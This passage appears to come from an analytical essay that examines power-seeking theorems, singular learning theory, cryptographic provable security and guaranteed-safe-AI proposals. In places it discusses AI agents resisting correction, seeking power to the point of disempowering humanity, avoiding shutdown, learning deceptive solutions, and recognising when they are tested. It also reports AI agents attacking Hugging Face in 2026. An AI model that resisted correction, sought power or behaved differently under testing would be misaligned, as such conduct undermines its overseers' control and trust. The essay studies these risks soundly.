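*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that many agents will pursue power to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and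 other people's welfare.

An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, dealt with resources directly. In their model, an agent divides resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to. Thorstad points out that if the agent cares most about the region where people live, the same model has it move resources there. The danger therefore comes entirely from what the agent values.

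Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion in "Instrumental Divergence". As Thorstad summarises it, if we assume little about how designers choose an agent's desires, we can expect only that it will tend to keep its options open, preserve its present aims and leave less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow's result is still not very reassuring, because an agent that protects its present aims has a reason to resist correction.

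Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

Thorstad is less convincing about how AI systems turn out in practice. He argues that broad training makes bizarre goals unlikely, and that the known examples of badly generalised goals come mostly from simple systems. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a good answer is weak evidence of how a system will act. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had presumably learned from at least as much human writing as GPT-4o. Their attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, but it shows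 that broad training doesn't reliably prevent harmful goals.

Unlike Losada's model, the power-seeking theorems rest on assumptions that researchers can state precisely and test one at a time. For example, a laboratory could train many copies of the same network from different random starting points, place each in an unfamiliar environment where it could shut itself down, and measure the fraction that avoid doing so. If that fraction were far below *n*/(*n* + 1), at least one assumption would be false for those networks. If it were close to *n*/(*n* + 1), the result would support applying the theorem to similar networks, though not yet to much more capable ones.

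## Singular learning theory: related mathematics under test now

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory for models such as neural networks, to which Thom's theorem usually doesn't apply because their weights are redundant. Some alignment researchers hope to use the theory to detect when a network acquires a new ability during training. Like catastrophe theory, singular learning theory studies the shape of a potential near its low points, and its supporters cite Thom. Unlike most cusp models, it has produced a numerical prediction that could easily have failed.

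### Networks that can memorise noise

Older learning theory offers guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data, but these are strong only if the model is too limited to fit arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that successful networks can fit arbitrary data. They trained Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million weights, on small pictures in ten categories, then replaced every label with a random one and trained it again.

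| Labels | Training images correct | New images correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real, with two standard measures against overfitting | 100% | 89.05% |
| Real, without them | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network trained on them does no better than guessing on new images. In a larger experiment with a million images in 1,000 categories, the network still memorised 95.20 percent of the random labels.

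One of the older measures, Rademacher complexity, is how well a model can match random labels on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the guarantee allows any error rate. Another measure, uniform stability, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain why the same network does well with real labels and badly with random ones. The old theorems are still true, but we can learn almost nothing about these networks from them.

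### Counting the settings that work

Watanabe's theory asks how many settings of the weights are almost as good as the best one. Let *K*(*w*) be how much worse the setting *w* predicts, on average, than the best setting, and let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of settings for which *K* is below *ε*. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, *V*(*ε*) behaves like

*c* *ε*^*λ* (log 1/*ε*)^(*m* − 1)

The exponent *λ* is the learning coefficient, *m* is its multiplicity and *c* is a constant. A small *λ* means that many settings meet even a very high standard.

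An ordinary model with two parameters and one best setting might have *K* = *w*₁² + *w*₂². *K* is below *ε* inside a circle of area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1, half the number of parameters. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another has a loss of the form *K* = *w*₁²*w*₂² if the right output is always zero. This *K* is zero when either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where *K* is below *ε* is 4√*ε* (1 + ½ log(1/*ε*)). The learning coefficient *λ* is therefore 1/2, with multiplicity 2.

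| *ε* | Area for *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Area for *w*₁²*w*₂² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |

Making the standard a hundred times stricter shrinks the area of the circle by a factor of 100, but the area around the cross by a factor of only about 6. At the centre of the cross, *K* has no curvature in any direction, so counting curved directions would wrongly give a *λ* of zero.

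*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) equivalently defines *λ* as the smallest *s* at which the integral of *K*^(−*s*) becomes infinite. For the cross, integrating over weights between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 − 2*s*)², so *λ* is 1/2 and the exponent 2 is the multiplicity. Most networks are much harder to analyze. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) can give only upper limits for some settings of networks with just three layers.

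The learning coefficient matters because of how a Bayesian learner works. Such a learner spreads its belief over all settings and shifts it towards those that make the data more probable. After *n* examples, settings with *K* well above 1/*n* have lost most of their share. A region whose best setting has average loss *L* therefore keeps a share of roughly e^(−*nL*) × *V*(1/*n*). Taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

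*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + constant

The learner favours the region with the lowest *F*. With 1,000 examples, the terms in *λ* and *m* add up to 6.9 for the ordinary model and 1.5 for the cross.

### Does it explain generalisation?

Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new data approaches *λ*/*n* as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. For an ordinary model, *λ* is half the number of parameters. With Inception's 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, that would give an excess loss of about 16, whereas guessing at random among ten categories gives a loss of only 2.3. If *λ* is far smaller than half the number of weights, the network's success is no longer paradoxical.

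Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that this doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low *λ* means that many parameter settings give nearly the same function, but that function need not be simple or plausible. As an example, Skalse described a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials and claimed that *x*⁴ had a lower *λ* in it than a constant. The example doesn't work as described, because both functions leave ten directions in parameter space free and have *λ* = 5/2.

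But a machine that does have the property Skalse wanted is easy to build. Let *f*(*x*) = *ux*² + *v*(1 − *u*)*x*. If *u* = 1, the function is *x*² whatever *v* is, so *λ* = 1/2. The machine gives the zero function only when *u* and *v* are both zero, so *λ* = 1 there. Many more settings lie close to *x*² than to zero, and a Bayesian learner with too little data to tell the two apart would favour *x*².

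In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent of the theory, thought it came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Murfet agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data, and accepted that some popular articles had led readers to think it does. Murfet saw the theory's present value in understanding sudden changes during learning.

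Other replies defended more of the theory. Patrick Forré, a professor in Amsterdam, pointed out that *λ* depends on how parameters map to functions, so the theory doesn't ignore that map, contrary to what Skalse had suggested. Another commenter argued that if a small network would describe the world well, a larger network fitting the same data has spare parts, which lower *λ*. This is a promising answer to Murfet's second question, but it needs an assumption about the world that Watanabe's theorems don't supply.

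The theory is about Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Surprisingly, Skalse was less worried about this difference than Murfet. Skalse, who had studied the generalisation of large networks with Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), thought the two methods behave similarly in practice. Murfet thought the gap was probably bigger.

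Another problem is that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data. Skalse noted that older theory already explains good generalisation in that limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that in large networks the errors could be enormous at realistic amounts of data. It also objects that the theorem needs the flat directions to be exactly flat. Adding a tiny penalty, 0.000001 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²), to the loss for the cross doubles the exact *λ* to 1, but would hardly affect a learner with 10,000 examples. The useful quantity is therefore how the volume behaves at the amount of data available, and the exact *λ* can be a poor guide to it.

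### From a pentagon to a hexagon

The best test of the theory so far is on a very small network. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the six. This is partly possible because only one of the six is non-zero at a time. The network assigns each number an arrow in a plane, and in its good solutions the arrows' tips are the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the numbers and neglects the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

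The network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss alone is to rotate the whole figure. That leaves 17 constrained directions, so *λ* = 8.5. At the pentagon, the parameters for the neglected number are also free, so *λ* = 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.04819 against 0.06874. The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the pentagon when data are scarce and switch to the hexagon when

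0.02055 *n* = 1.5 log *n* + 2.75

The last number comes from the learner's initial beliefs, which favour small weights. The solution is *n* = 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the beliefs of actual Bayesian learners, using ten datasets for each value of *n*, and saw the switch happen somewhere between *n* = 600 and *n* = 700.

We can check whether *λ* contributed anything by replacing it, as we did with Thom's theorem in the dog model. If both solutions had *λ* = 9, half the number of parameters, the predicted switch would come at 134. The learning coefficient therefore affected the prediction, and the prediction could have failed, since the switch in the samples could have come at 134 or at 2,000. None of the numbers in the equation was fitted to the samples. But Chen and colleagues had to choose an approximation for the last term, which they described as poorly understood, and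 leaving that term out would have moved the prediction to about 445.

Watanabe's difficult mathematics contributed much less. Both values of *λ* are half the number of constrained directions, which a careful student could count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods are enough for solutions of this kind.

They never saw gradient descent make the same switch. A Bayesian learner's beliefs end up in the best region wherever they started, like the ball in the cusp model when random knocks are strong enough to carry it over hills. Gradient descent may stay in the pentagon's valley because the way to the hexagon leads uphill, which makes it more like the ball in treacle.

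Chen and colleagues did see gradient descent jump between other shapes, including from a square to a pentagon. Seven of 30 additional runs contained such jumps. Each time, the loss fell and the estimated *λ* rose, as expected from the theory. Chen and colleagues proposed that every jump in ordinary training corresponds to a Bayesian switch between the same two solutions. A Bayesian switch need not have a matching jump in training, so the missing jump to a hexagon doesn't count against the hypothesis. A jump that lowered the loss, *λ* and the constant together would refute it. They found no such jump, though in two cases the calculation was too uncertain to tell.

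### Stages in a language model

The alignment claim extends well beyond polygons. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) proposed tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. In a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland compared AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who needed a science of their machines to prevent disasters. If a change in *λ* marks a change in what a network is learning, developers could look for problems before they appear in its behaviour.

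Research on singular learning theory draws explicitly on catastrophe theory. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Thom's 1972 book for the idea that flat places in a potential can produce development in stages. Chen and colleagues cite a catastrophe theory textbook for a similar principle. A network's loss is a potential by design, so these researchers avoid the most damaging objection to the prison model. They don't use Thom's list of seven catastrophes, and they study how flatness changes throughout training instead of only at the moment of a jump.

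Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and estimated *λ* throughout training. Their method moves the weights at random near their current values, while penalising high loss, and measures how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings also give low loss, the rise is small and the estimate of *λ* is low. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model could do.

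| Training steps | What the model learned |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | Which word fragments commonly follow one another |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, and how to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | Parts that continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | Nothing they could identify |

The parts in the fourth stage, called induction heads, let a model that has read "Anna Keller" predict "Keller" the next time it reads "Anna". A second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit straight-line relationships. It also went through five stages, and researchers again found no matching change in the fifth. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main change in the language model's fifth stage as undetermined.

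Four matches out of five is encouraging, and retraining from different random starting points gave similar stages. But the theory did not predict in advance when a stage would begin or what the model would learn in it, and a researcher who searches a long stretch of training for any notable change will often find one. In a stricter test, one team would set the stage boundaries from *λ* alone, and a second team that had not seen them would date the changes in behaviour.

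The theory usually describes switches that lower the loss and raise *λ*, as in the polygons, but *λ* fell during the language model's third stage. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for such falls. They correctly note that a fall in *λ* at constant loss would also lower the free energy. But if the theory allows *λ* to rise or fall, it needs to predict when each will happen.

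The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2025), replaces "Drives" with "and" in the title and describes the evidence as suggestive. This is a good correction, because the experiments show that degeneracy and development changed together but don't show that one caused the other.

### Whether curvature is enough

The theory would add little to practice if *λ* tracked only what older measures that take less computation already track. Hoogland and colleagues found that standard measures of curvature in their smaller model did not show the clear boundaries that *λ* did. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) made a much more detailed comparison in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights.

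They chose the task of closing nested brackets, which the model did correctly 59.5 percent of the time. By switching off parts of the model and watching its predictions, they identified 26 parts that were mostly responsible for closing the brackets. This method didn't use the geometry of the loss, so the geometry might not have matched its results. They then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 parts at 154 points in training.

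Almost all of the estimate came from curvature. As long as the weights stayed close enough to their trained values to preserve the model's predictions, everything beyond curvature typically contributed 0.032 percent. The estimate also never levelled off, although the theory implies that it should as the method penalises high loss more heavily. It grew about 16-fold when the penalty was made 100 times stronger. A single *λ* reported for such a model therefore partly reflects the chosen penalty.

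The usual method of estimating *λ* has a different problem. In Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The estimate therefore does not describe the trained model's immediate surroundings, although the theorem requires it to. Even so, it correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was, while none of the properly local measures tracked that ability. The estimate may be a useful indicator, but Watanabe's theorem is not a reason to trust it. Chen and colleagues had also found that the method sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible for *λ*, although it still ranked the solutions correctly.

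Ji and colleagues also tested whether the geometry reveals what individual parts do. Changes in a part's total curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the model depended on that part. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced that part's importance with the median for the whole model, so most of the match came from a trend that all the parts shared. Another curvature measure had a correlation of 0.97. It measures how the predictions change when someone turns a part's output slightly up or down, so its agreement with the effect of turning the part off is not surprising.

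The learning coefficient still has an advantage over the "tension" of the prisoners at Gartree because its exact definition lets researchers show that an estimate of it is wrong, as they have done. The bracket study covers one model and one artificial task, and its results may not carry over to others. Even within that model, one estimate of *λ* ranked the parts much as switching them off did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in ordinary text.

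### Using the geometry for safety

Researchers have already applied these methods to larger systems. Ji and colleagues list uses of *λ* and related measures on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on a 9-billion-weight model that scores other models' answers. Levine reports that related methods have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-weight model, but says that stages have so far been tracked only in fairly small networks and that validation of this tracking is preliminary.

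A more ambitious plan is to choose what a network learns. When two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data gives more probability to the one with the lower *λ*. *Patterning* (2026) builds on this to steer training towards one solution over another. For alignment, the hope would be to make an honest way of scoring well easier to learn than a deceptive one. This depends on whether gradient descent also tends to find solutions with lower *λ*, and whether someone can tell the honest solution from the deceptive one.

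A dangerous ability may also be harder to detect than induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning to use earlier text, to produce visible plateaus in *λ* for a whole network. Learning to recognise when developers are testing the model might change only a small part of the network. Researchers can estimate *λ* for separate parts or particular kinds of data, which might reveal smaller changes, but they would still have to work out what the model had learned.

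## What proofs of safety and proofs of impossibility cover

Studying how a network learns can give evidence about its behaviour, but some researchers want proof that an AI system is safe. Others claim to have proved that no capable system can be safe. Both kinds of proof apply only to systems that fit their definitions and assumptions, but people often read them too broadly. Cryptographers have argued about this problem for decades, because they also try to prove that systems are secure against clever opponents.

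### What "provable security" proves

Cryptographers call a public-key encryption scheme "provably secure" if they have proved that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. This kind of proof is called a reduction. They rely on reductions because they can't yet prove outright that a practical public-key scheme is hard to break.

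The strength of the guarantee depends on how much work the reduction adds. Suppose the best known way to solve the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the reduction turns any attack of *T* steps into a solution of 2⁶⁰ × *T* steps. An attack must take at least 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸ steps, since a faster one would solve the problem in fewer steps than any known method. A thousand computers that each perform a trillion steps per second would need about 10 million billion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only three and a half days for 2⁶⁸.

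The proof leaves open whether an attack of 2⁶⁸ steps exists. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, call the extra factor a tightness gap and describe what can happen when designers ignore it. The designers of the MQDSS signature scheme intended one version to provide 128 bits of security, meaning that a forger should need about 2¹²⁸ operations. In 2019, two researchers found an attack that needs 2⁹⁵, about 9 billion times fewer. The security proof was still correct, because it showed only that forgery becomes infeasible as the scheme's parameters grow. The designers had warned that the proof could not justify any specific choice of parameters.

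Asymptotic guarantees about AI training, which Resolution hopes to prove, could have the same weakness. A training method might become safe only with more data than a developer can obtain.

### How security proofs have failed

Koblitz and Menezes divide a security proof into four components, and each has failed in practice.

| Component | Example | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the system | Bluetooth pairing | The proof described a stricter check than the one in real devices |
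| Definition of the attacker | RSA-OAEP encryption | Attackers could learn secrets from error messages, or from how long a computer took to reject a message |
| Assumptions | Multilinear maps, a tool for building advanced protocols | Researchers refuted four versions of the assumption |
| Proof | OAEP encryption | The argument covered only a weaker kind of attack |

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994 to scramble a message before encrypting it with a function such as RSA. It became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed it was provably secure even against an attacker who can get other messages decrypted. That belief was mistaken, but no one noticed the error for seven years, until Shoup pointed it out in *OAEP Reconsidered*.

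The proof replaces the real decryption service with a simulator that doesn't have the private key. The simulator computes its answers from the random values that the attacker requested while preparing messages. If its answers are always correct, the attacker learns nothing new from the real service. But the simulator sometimes needs a random value that was used to encrypt the target message and that the attacker never requested. Supplying that value would make the argument circular, because the simulator would already have what the attacker was supposed to help it find. The proof therefore held only for attackers who stop requesting decryptions once they have seen the encrypted target message.

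Shoup also showed that no standard reduction could fill the gap for OAEP in general. Users of the standard had been relying on an invalid argument, but OAEP combined with RSA turned out to be secure, in an idealised model, because of algebraic properties special to RSA. Shoup wrote that this happened "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved that Bluetooth's method for pairing devices was secure. His theorem was true, but its description of the method was wrong. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, but in real devices the six-digit number depended on only one of the point's two coordinates. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could change the other coordinate to zero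 without affecting the numbers. A quarter of the time, both devices then settled on a secret key of zero, which the intruder also knew. The protocol in Lindell's proof would almost certainly have detected this attack.

### Goldreich's defence of rigour

Koblitz and Menezes published their first critique of provable security in 2004. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critique's claims "utterly wrong". The editor of the journal that printed the critique added a preface describing it as a position paper, and Goldreich thought the journal should publish it only in that form.

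Goldreich argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline, because attackers look for situations the designer did not imagine, where intuition about normal use is little help. Designers should therefore make assumptions only about an attacker's computing power, not the attacker's strategy. This argument also applies to AI alignment, since a capable system that worked against its operators would look for situations they had overlooked.

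Goldreich also thought the critics had missed the main advance since the 1980s, which was better definitions. If "secure" means that nobody can work out the secret key, then a scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted is secure. If it means that nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme can meet the definition by encrypting only the second half. According to Goldreich, people had proved real schemes secure under definitions like these, and attackers later broke those schemes.

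A definition can also be so weak that everything satisfies it. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a man whose formula was supposed to mean that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton went to the board and proved that every function satisfies the formula. The man was not embarrassed and said they would just have to find another formula to prove. A reader can quickly check for such problems by looking for an obviously unsafe system that meets the specification.

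Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs make designers more precise and can rule out whole categories of attack. But they list ten major security proofs with errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences, and partly blame the pressure to publish quickly. Goldreich replied that errors are a reason to apply rigorous methods more carefully. He added that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often, which is plausible, though he gave no count.

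They disagree about the "random oracle model", in which a cryptographer pretends that a fixed scrambling function gives completely random answers. Goldreich wanted to abolish the model because people mistake security in it for real security. Koblitz and Menezes, though critics of provable security, defend this idealised model because researchers have found only contrived schemes that are secure in it and insecure in reality. Both sides accept proofs in principle but disagree about which assumptions linking a proof to reality deserve trust.

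### Two hardness hypotheses refuted in 2026

A reduction also loses its force if the hard problem it relies on turns out to be easier than experts thought. This happened in October 2026 to much of fine-grained complexity, the field that studies how fast computers can solve problems they can already solve in a reasonable time.

Two central problems in fine-grained complexity are 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps by the textbook method. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method can lower either exponent, even slightly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*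 (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. Within the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler argument with smaller improvements to the exponents.

Many other results depended on these hypotheses. One of them concerns testing whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a straight line. We can turn a list of different numbers into points by plotting each number *a* at (*a*, *a*³). Three of these points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and −3 give (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which lie on a line with slope 7. A fast test for points on a line would therefore give a fast method for 3SUM, so researchers concluded that no such test was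 likely to exist.

This reduction is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the geometric problem is hard. It doesn't make that problem easy either, because it converts numbers into points, not points into numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore list the geometric problem as open. Where reductions run in both directions, the new algorithm speeds up every problem in the group, including a standard way of comparing the structures of RNA molecules.

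The improvement is tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only 1.6 percent smaller than *n*², and the new algorithm also has an enormous fixed overhead. A list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the lower exponent halved the work. The weaker claim that 3SUM takes roughly *n*² steps in practice would still be right.

The hypotheses seemed safe partly because researchers had failed to find faster algorithms for so many connected problems. But when problems are connected, one missing technique can explain all the failures, so they are weaker evidence than failures on the same number of unrelated problems. Researchers also already knew that 3SUM and shortest paths become much easier in some more powerful models of computation, which was a warning sign. They know of no such shortcuts for testing whether a logical formula can be true, and the separate hypothesis about that problem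 has not been disproved.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the refutation a great success for the field, since "the hypotheses were made to be tested". This description is fair because researchers had named the hypotheses and stated them precisely, so everyone could see which conclusions had lost their support.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proofs about AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their coauthors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

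- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** something that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, water enters only through the valve, at no more than 10 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. Engineers add a device that keeps the valve shut for the next minute whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres. If the tank holds 90 litres or less, it will hold at most 100 a minute later. If it holds more than 90, the level can't rise. So a tank that starts with no more than 100 litres never overflows.

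The proof holds whatever the AI system does, even if it tries to cause a flood, and nobody has to understand the neural network inside it. But if rain can get into the tank, the world model is wrong and the tank may overflow. An engineer who added rain to the model would find that no rule for the valve can work, because rain can fill the tank while the valve is shut. The engineer would then know to install a drain, and knowing that might be more useful than the original proof.

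Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving that far without one. The conditions may also change, for example if people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

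Some writers compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. Bridge builders also had the advantage of learning from collapses.

The hardest requirement in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system is that the world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. For the tank, this means finding every way that water can get in. For a chatbot that must never cause harm, it means modelling how people will react to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is difficult to define formally. They suggest using several models or specifications at once, and overestimating dangers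 where possible.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for most of the world. Biology and much of chemistry have nothing like a complete set of rules, and even complete rules would be of little use without accurate data about starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write formally verified software, but thought developing such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive.

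Supporters reply that the past difficulty of formal verification is a poor guide to its future difficulty, because AI is making proofs and verified software much easier to produce. They add that more capable attackers will make informal methods less adequate. These are good reasons to expect more verified software, but they don't answer the objection about biology, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the underlying model of a cell more accurate.

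Guarantees are most promising where engineers can restrict how a system affects the world, as they can with a valve or a computer's access to files. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the related idea of turning parts of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. As an example of the limits, it notes that a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother.

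### What a perceptron cannot compute

Proofs of impossibility have the same four parts as proofs of safety, and the perceptron is a good example of a sound one. A single-layer perceptron is an early kind of neural network. With two inputs, it calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*, or 0 otherwise. It can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To do so, it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

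| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | XOR | What this requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last row. Training can't help, because the weights it would have to find don't exist.

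Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 0.5, and another outputs 1 when the sum is greater than 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5. This network computes XOR in all four cases.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For example, such a network can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd only if at least one of its fixed feature detectors is connected to every input. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute XOR, but they suspected that studying them would be fruitless. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, though the theorems did not support that conclusion. In the 1980s researchers popularised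 an effective way to train networks with several layers, and today's leading AI systems all use many layers.

### All programs and chosen programs

Some writers argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is safe. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never outputs a dangerous instruction". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

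To prove this for this example, we can take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* silently and then outputs a dangerous instruction. The new program is dangerous if and only if *P* finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

But the theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular programs. One that prints "0" and stops, for example, is easy to verify. Developers choose which programs to build, so they can look for a useful class of programs whose safety they can check.

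One proposal is to build only systems that provably halt. This rules out the program in the proof, but safety can still be undecidable if the number of possible inputs is infinite. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run *P* for *n* steps, and output the dangerous instruction only if *P* has finished by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every *n* only if *P* never finishes, so deciding whether it is safe requires deciding whether *P* halts.

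If developers also limit the system to finitely many inputs, the question becomes decidable, because a checker could in principle try them all. Language models meet both conditions when they write a response of limited length to a prompt of limited length. But trying every prompt is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 fragments. A practical proof would have to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, as the proof about the water tank does.

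### The "Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that alignment is infeasible even without undecidability. Yao begins with an informal paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule of good behaviour, but teaching those rules would require examples that only a complete list could supply. By the same reasoning, a network couldn't learn to translate French, because nobody can list all the rules for that either. Yet networks do learn such skills from incomplete examples, though they make some mistakes. The paradox therefore counts only against perfect safety. Yao concludes at one point that "perfect AI safety" is impossible, but claims in the abstract that alignment itself rests on a contradiction.

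Yao then presents five "pillars of impossibility". According to one of them, the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so a random setting would have zero probability of being safe. One counterexample is a network that multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by its only weight, *w*, and replaces negative results with zero. If only outputs above 1 are harmful, this network is safe whenever *w* is at most 1, so a weight chosen uniformly between −2 and 2 has a three-quarters chance of being safe.

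In the proof sketch, Yao points out that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is thin, and in this example it is the single point *w* = 1. A thin boundary doesn't make the safe region thin, just as France has area even though its border has none.

Yao's own experiment also fails to support the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none. Safe policies were rare in that test, but rarity matters much less than measure zero would, because developers don't choose weights at random.

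Another pillar is a counting argument. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer to two yes-or-no inputs can take 16 forms. Yao supposes that only one form is safe, so the safe fraction is 1 in 16, and it shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. The fraction is small because of that assumption. If a "yes" is harmful for only one of the four input combinations, 8 of the 16 forms are safe.

### When verification is hard

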